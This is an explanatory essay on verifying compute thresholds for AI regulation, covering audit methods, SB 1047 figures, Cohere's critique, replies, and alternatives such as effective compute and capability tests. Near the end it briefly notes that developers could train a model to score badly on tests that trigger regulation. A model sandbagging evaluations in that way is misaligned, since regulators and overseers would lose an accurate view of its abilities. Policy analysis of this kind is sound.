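| Test | Who could check it | Likely false alarm | Likely miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| All operations on a cluster | Auditor, or a cloud provider with chip readings | Firm with many experiments | Work done elsewhere |
| Chip-hours at a fixed rate for each chip type | Cloud provider, from its bills | Firm that mostly answers users | Firm with high utilisation |
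| Cluster capacity | Inspector or chip seller | Cloud provider that trains nothing | Long run on a small cluster |
| Cost of one training run | Accountant, with job records | Old model design that wastes compute | Efficient run on cheap chips |
| All spending on research computing | Accountant | Company with many small models | Firm that gets chips free from a partner |
| Revenue | Company's auditor | Large company with a modest model | Start-up with a huge model |

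Capacity is the easiest to inspect but reveals least about any particular model.

Measuring the cost of a training run also requires deciding what counts as training, because someone has to choose which invoices belong to the run. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have combined a threshold of 10^26 operations with a training cost above $100 million. At Heim and Koessler's price, $100 million buys about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP. If a dollar buys twice as much computation every 2.1 years, the same sum would buy about 2.9 × 10^26 FLOP after one doubling. As computing gets cheaper, a fixed cost threshold therefore exempts larger runs, while a fixed compute threshold covers more developers.

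Total spending on research computing avoids the allocation problem, since an accountant needs only the sum. Its weakness, like that of a cluster's total, is that it describes the company and not the model.

Revenue is the best-audited number in the table but has the weakest connection to what a model can do. California and New York sensibly use it as a second condition, to reserve the heaviest duties for companies that can afford them. If revenue were the only test, the rules would cover a supermarket chain with a small chatbot but not a well-funded laboratory with no customers. A test that combined research spending and compute would be harder to evade than either alone, because a developer would have to falsify its financial accounts as well as its technical declaration.

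### Critics of compute thresholds

Some critics think compute is the wrong thing to measure, whether the count is coarse or precise. One such critique, Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), is based on an essay by Sara Hooker. Cohere develops language models, and Hooker led its research lab at the time.

Cohere accepts that thresholds work in medicine and aviation, such as those for low birth weight or the risk of hitting obstacles near an airport, because what they measure is clearly related to harm. It argues that in AI, better data, fine-tuning and new architectures can all improve a model without much extra compute, and that risk also depends on how people use the model. Thresholds could then reward developers for gaming the number, burden large models that are no more dangerous than small ones, and divert safety staff from harms that are already happening.

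Its evidence includes small models that beat much larger ones. Meta's Llama 3 8B, for example, outperforms Falcon 180B, which has more than 22 times as many parameters. But training compute also depends on the number of training tokens, which was about 15 trillion for Llama and 3.5 trillion for Falcon. By the usual formula, Llama took 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP to train and Falcon took 3.8 × 10^24, or about five times as much. The smaller model still did better with less compute, which supports the criticism, but less strongly than the model sizes suggest.

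Cohere also objected in 2024 that existing models were unlikely to meet the thresholds, so regulators would overlook present risks. That objection is out of date, since developers have trained many models above 10^25 FLOP and some above 10^26.

Other evidence supports the critics. According to Erben and colleagues, compute partly predicts average performance over many tasks but doesn't reliably predict performance on individual tasks. The worst harms may depend on a single ability, such as designing a toxin. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes MegaSyn, a drug-discovery program that researchers set to look for toxic molecules instead of safe ones. In under six hours, it found tens of thousands of candidates, including known chemical agents. Specialised models like this can be dangerous at a tiny fraction of 10^25 FLOP.

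Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker raises real problems but misjudges the purpose of thresholds. They see thresholds only as a way to select models for evaluation, and would leave specialised models to other laws. This reply works if regulators carry out the evaluations. If they treat the threshold as a final judgement on a model, most of Cohere's objections apply.

Besides abolition, Cohere suggests dynamic thresholds and a clearer method for counting FLOP. Erben and colleagues similarly propose a threshold that stays at one tenth of the compute of the largest known training run. That run is about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, so the threshold would now be about 5 × 10^25. This would keep the law focused on the most advanced models, but one developer's unverified figure could change the threshold for everyone.

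Another option is "effective compute", which adjusts for better algorithms as economists adjust prices for inflation. If better algorithms double the value of compute every nine months, 10^25 FLOP in 2026 would correspond to 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP at 2023 efficiency. This should track capability better than a raw count, but *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* points out that there is no agreed way to calculate it. A regulator would also have to verify a developer's algorithms as well as its operation count.

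Capability tests come closest to measuring what the critics care about. According to the same article, they are much harder for outsiders to verify than compute, because evaluators use different methods, need extensive access, and can't prove that a model lacks an ability. Developers could also train a model to score badly on the tests that trigger regulation.

That comparison somewhat undervalues capability tests. A regulator with access to a model can test it again next year with better methods, but an auditor can check an old compute figure only if the logs survive.
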